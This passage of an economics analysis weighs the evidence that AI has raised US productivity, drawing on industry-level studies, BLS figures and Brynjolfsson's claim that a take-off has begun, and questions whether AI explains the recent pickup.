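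Neither figure measures productivity. In Furman's simulation, the data centres and the stock market together also lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If output was 0.6 percent higher and employment about 0.3 percent higher, output per worker rose by at most about 0.3 percent. Output per hour has risen nearly 3 percent above its old trend since mid-2022, so the extra demand explains at most about a tenth of the gain. Furman left out any direct productivity gains from using AI or the new data centres. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

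Higher prices, rather than extra computing capacity, also account for part of the increase in spending. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that the boom has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other things that data centres need.

### Which industries sped up

If AI caused the pickup, industries that use AI heavily should account for most of it. Two studies test this with the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks firms whether they use AI.

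*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compares 2010–19 with the period from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. It calculates each industry's contribution to national growth in output per hour from the industry's own growth rate and its share of value added. The contributions added up to 1.2 percentage points a year in the earlier period and about 2.5 in the later one. The largest came from retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate, which had also led before the pandemic. The contributions of these four industries nearly doubled on average.

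Some of the details suggest that AI contributed. Within information, the gains moved from broadcasting and telecommunications to data processing, hosting and publishing. Within professional services, computer systems design was one of the main contributors. But mining and nondurable manufacturing, which are not leading users of AI, also went from small or negative contributions to sizeable positive ones.

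Çakır Melek and Miller then ranked industries from the lowest contributor to the highest and added up the contributions. The total did not become positive until they had included industries producing about 64 percent of value added, so a small group supplied nearly all the net gain. Gains were more concentrated than in 2010–19. This could mean that early adopters were pulling ahead, as in the early years of information technology. It could also be partly chance, because three-year averages vary more than ten-year averages, which pushes more industries to the extremes.

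Çakır Melek and Miller also compared AI use with growth in output per hour from late 2023 to mid-2025. An industry with 10 percentage points more firms using AI had about 2 points more annual growth. AI use explained 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries. The relationship is too strong to be the effect of AI alone, because AI use by a tenth of firms would then add 2 points a year to growth across the economy, well above the whole 1.3-point pickup. They note that causality can run both ways. Fast-growing industries such as software may have been the first to try AI.

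A better test is whether the industries that use AI most also increased their contributions to growth in output per hour the most. AI use explained less than 3 percent of the variation across industries in how much those contributions changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers reported using AI.

Syverson made a similar comparison over a longer period. He calculated each sector's contribution to productivity growth by weighting the sector's growth by its share of hours worked. He then compared the change in average contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with AI use in 2025. The relationship was positive, but retail weakened it because it had a large acceleration and used little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubled and was much less likely to be due to chance.

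He admitted that this was "thin statistical ice". But retail accounts for an important part of the pickup. Its TFP rose 6.0 percent in 2024, more than in any AI-heavy sector, such as information, for which the BLS table gives a comparable figure. Leaving retail out may give a clearer view of AI's effect elsewhere, but it leaves the speedup in retail unexplained. His later period also starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so it includes gains that generative AI cannot have produced.

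The latest industry figures do not show the gains spreading. In the BLS estimates for 2025, published on 20 November 2026, TFP rose in 7 of 19 major industries, led by wholesale trade, according to Targeted News Service. For 2024, the BLS had reported gains in 13 of 21, led by retail and farming. Wholesale TFP had fallen 1.2 percent that year, and Çakır Melek and Miller had found that the industry was holding back national growth. When the leading industries change this quickly, the gains are more likely to reflect short-run swings in demand and measurement than the steady spread of a technology.

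Software is the exception. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) found that output per hour at software publishers rose 12.9 percent in 2025, after 4.0 percent in 2024. AI is also most capable at programming. If software publishers produced 2 percent of business output, the extra 9 points would have added about 0.2 points to national growth, which is noticeable for one small industry but less than a third of the 0.7-point acceleration. Output per hour at couriers fell 8.5 percent in 2025.

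### Whether the take-off has begun

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible. Ma (2026) describes his evidence in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. The BLS had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP seemed to be growing 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He concluded that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase".

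The figures weakened within weeks. According to the official March estimates, reported in FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026), nonfarm business output grew at an annual rate of only 1.5 percent in the fourth quarter, and output per hour grew 2.1 percent in 2025 as a whole. Output per hour in the fourth quarter was 2.5 percent higher than a year earlier, which is closer to his figure. The downward revision of 403,000 jobs was only about a quarter of 1 percent of American payrolls.

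The fall in TFP growth is a bigger problem for Brynjolfsson's argument. Measured TFP growth should be unusually high in the harvest phase, but it fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent in 2025. Carollo and colleagues also find that most firms use AI little or not at all, and Brynjolfsson himself describes only "a small cohort of power users". If most firms have yet to reorganise, the economy should still be in the investment phase.

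Some doubters make stronger claims than others. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, said in February that AI was not yet visible in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Klein (2026) found in *AI, Productivity, and Rates* that output per hour had grown about 2 percent over the year to mid-2026, only slightly faster than the 2004–19 trend. Like Brynjolfsson's estimate, Klein's covers a single year, which is too short to identify a trend. Carollo and colleagues accept that productivity has picked up but attribute this to causes older than generative AI.

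*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, quotes two more economists. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD said that the gains of 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP and that TFP was falling in 2026. In the official figures, however, TFP supplied half of the growth in output per hour in 2024. Furman guessed that AI had contributed about 0.5 points in total since 2019, or little more than a tenth of the gain over the old trend. He thinks only about one firm in ten has learnt to use AI well, and that some others have become less productive because they hired people to experiment with it.

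For Brynjolfsson to be right, TFP growth would have to recover, and the gains would have to spread from software to other industries that use AI heavily. He has said that several more periods of strong growth are needed to confirm the trend. He would also need evidence that firms' spending on reorganisation had levelled off.

Better job matches, harder work and slow growth in hours can each raise output per hour for a time, but not indefinitely. If they caused the pickup, as the doubters argue, productivity growth should fall back towards 1.5 percent once firms start hiring normally again. Firms had not done so by the third quarter of 2026, when hours were growing at an annual rate of only 0.1 percent.
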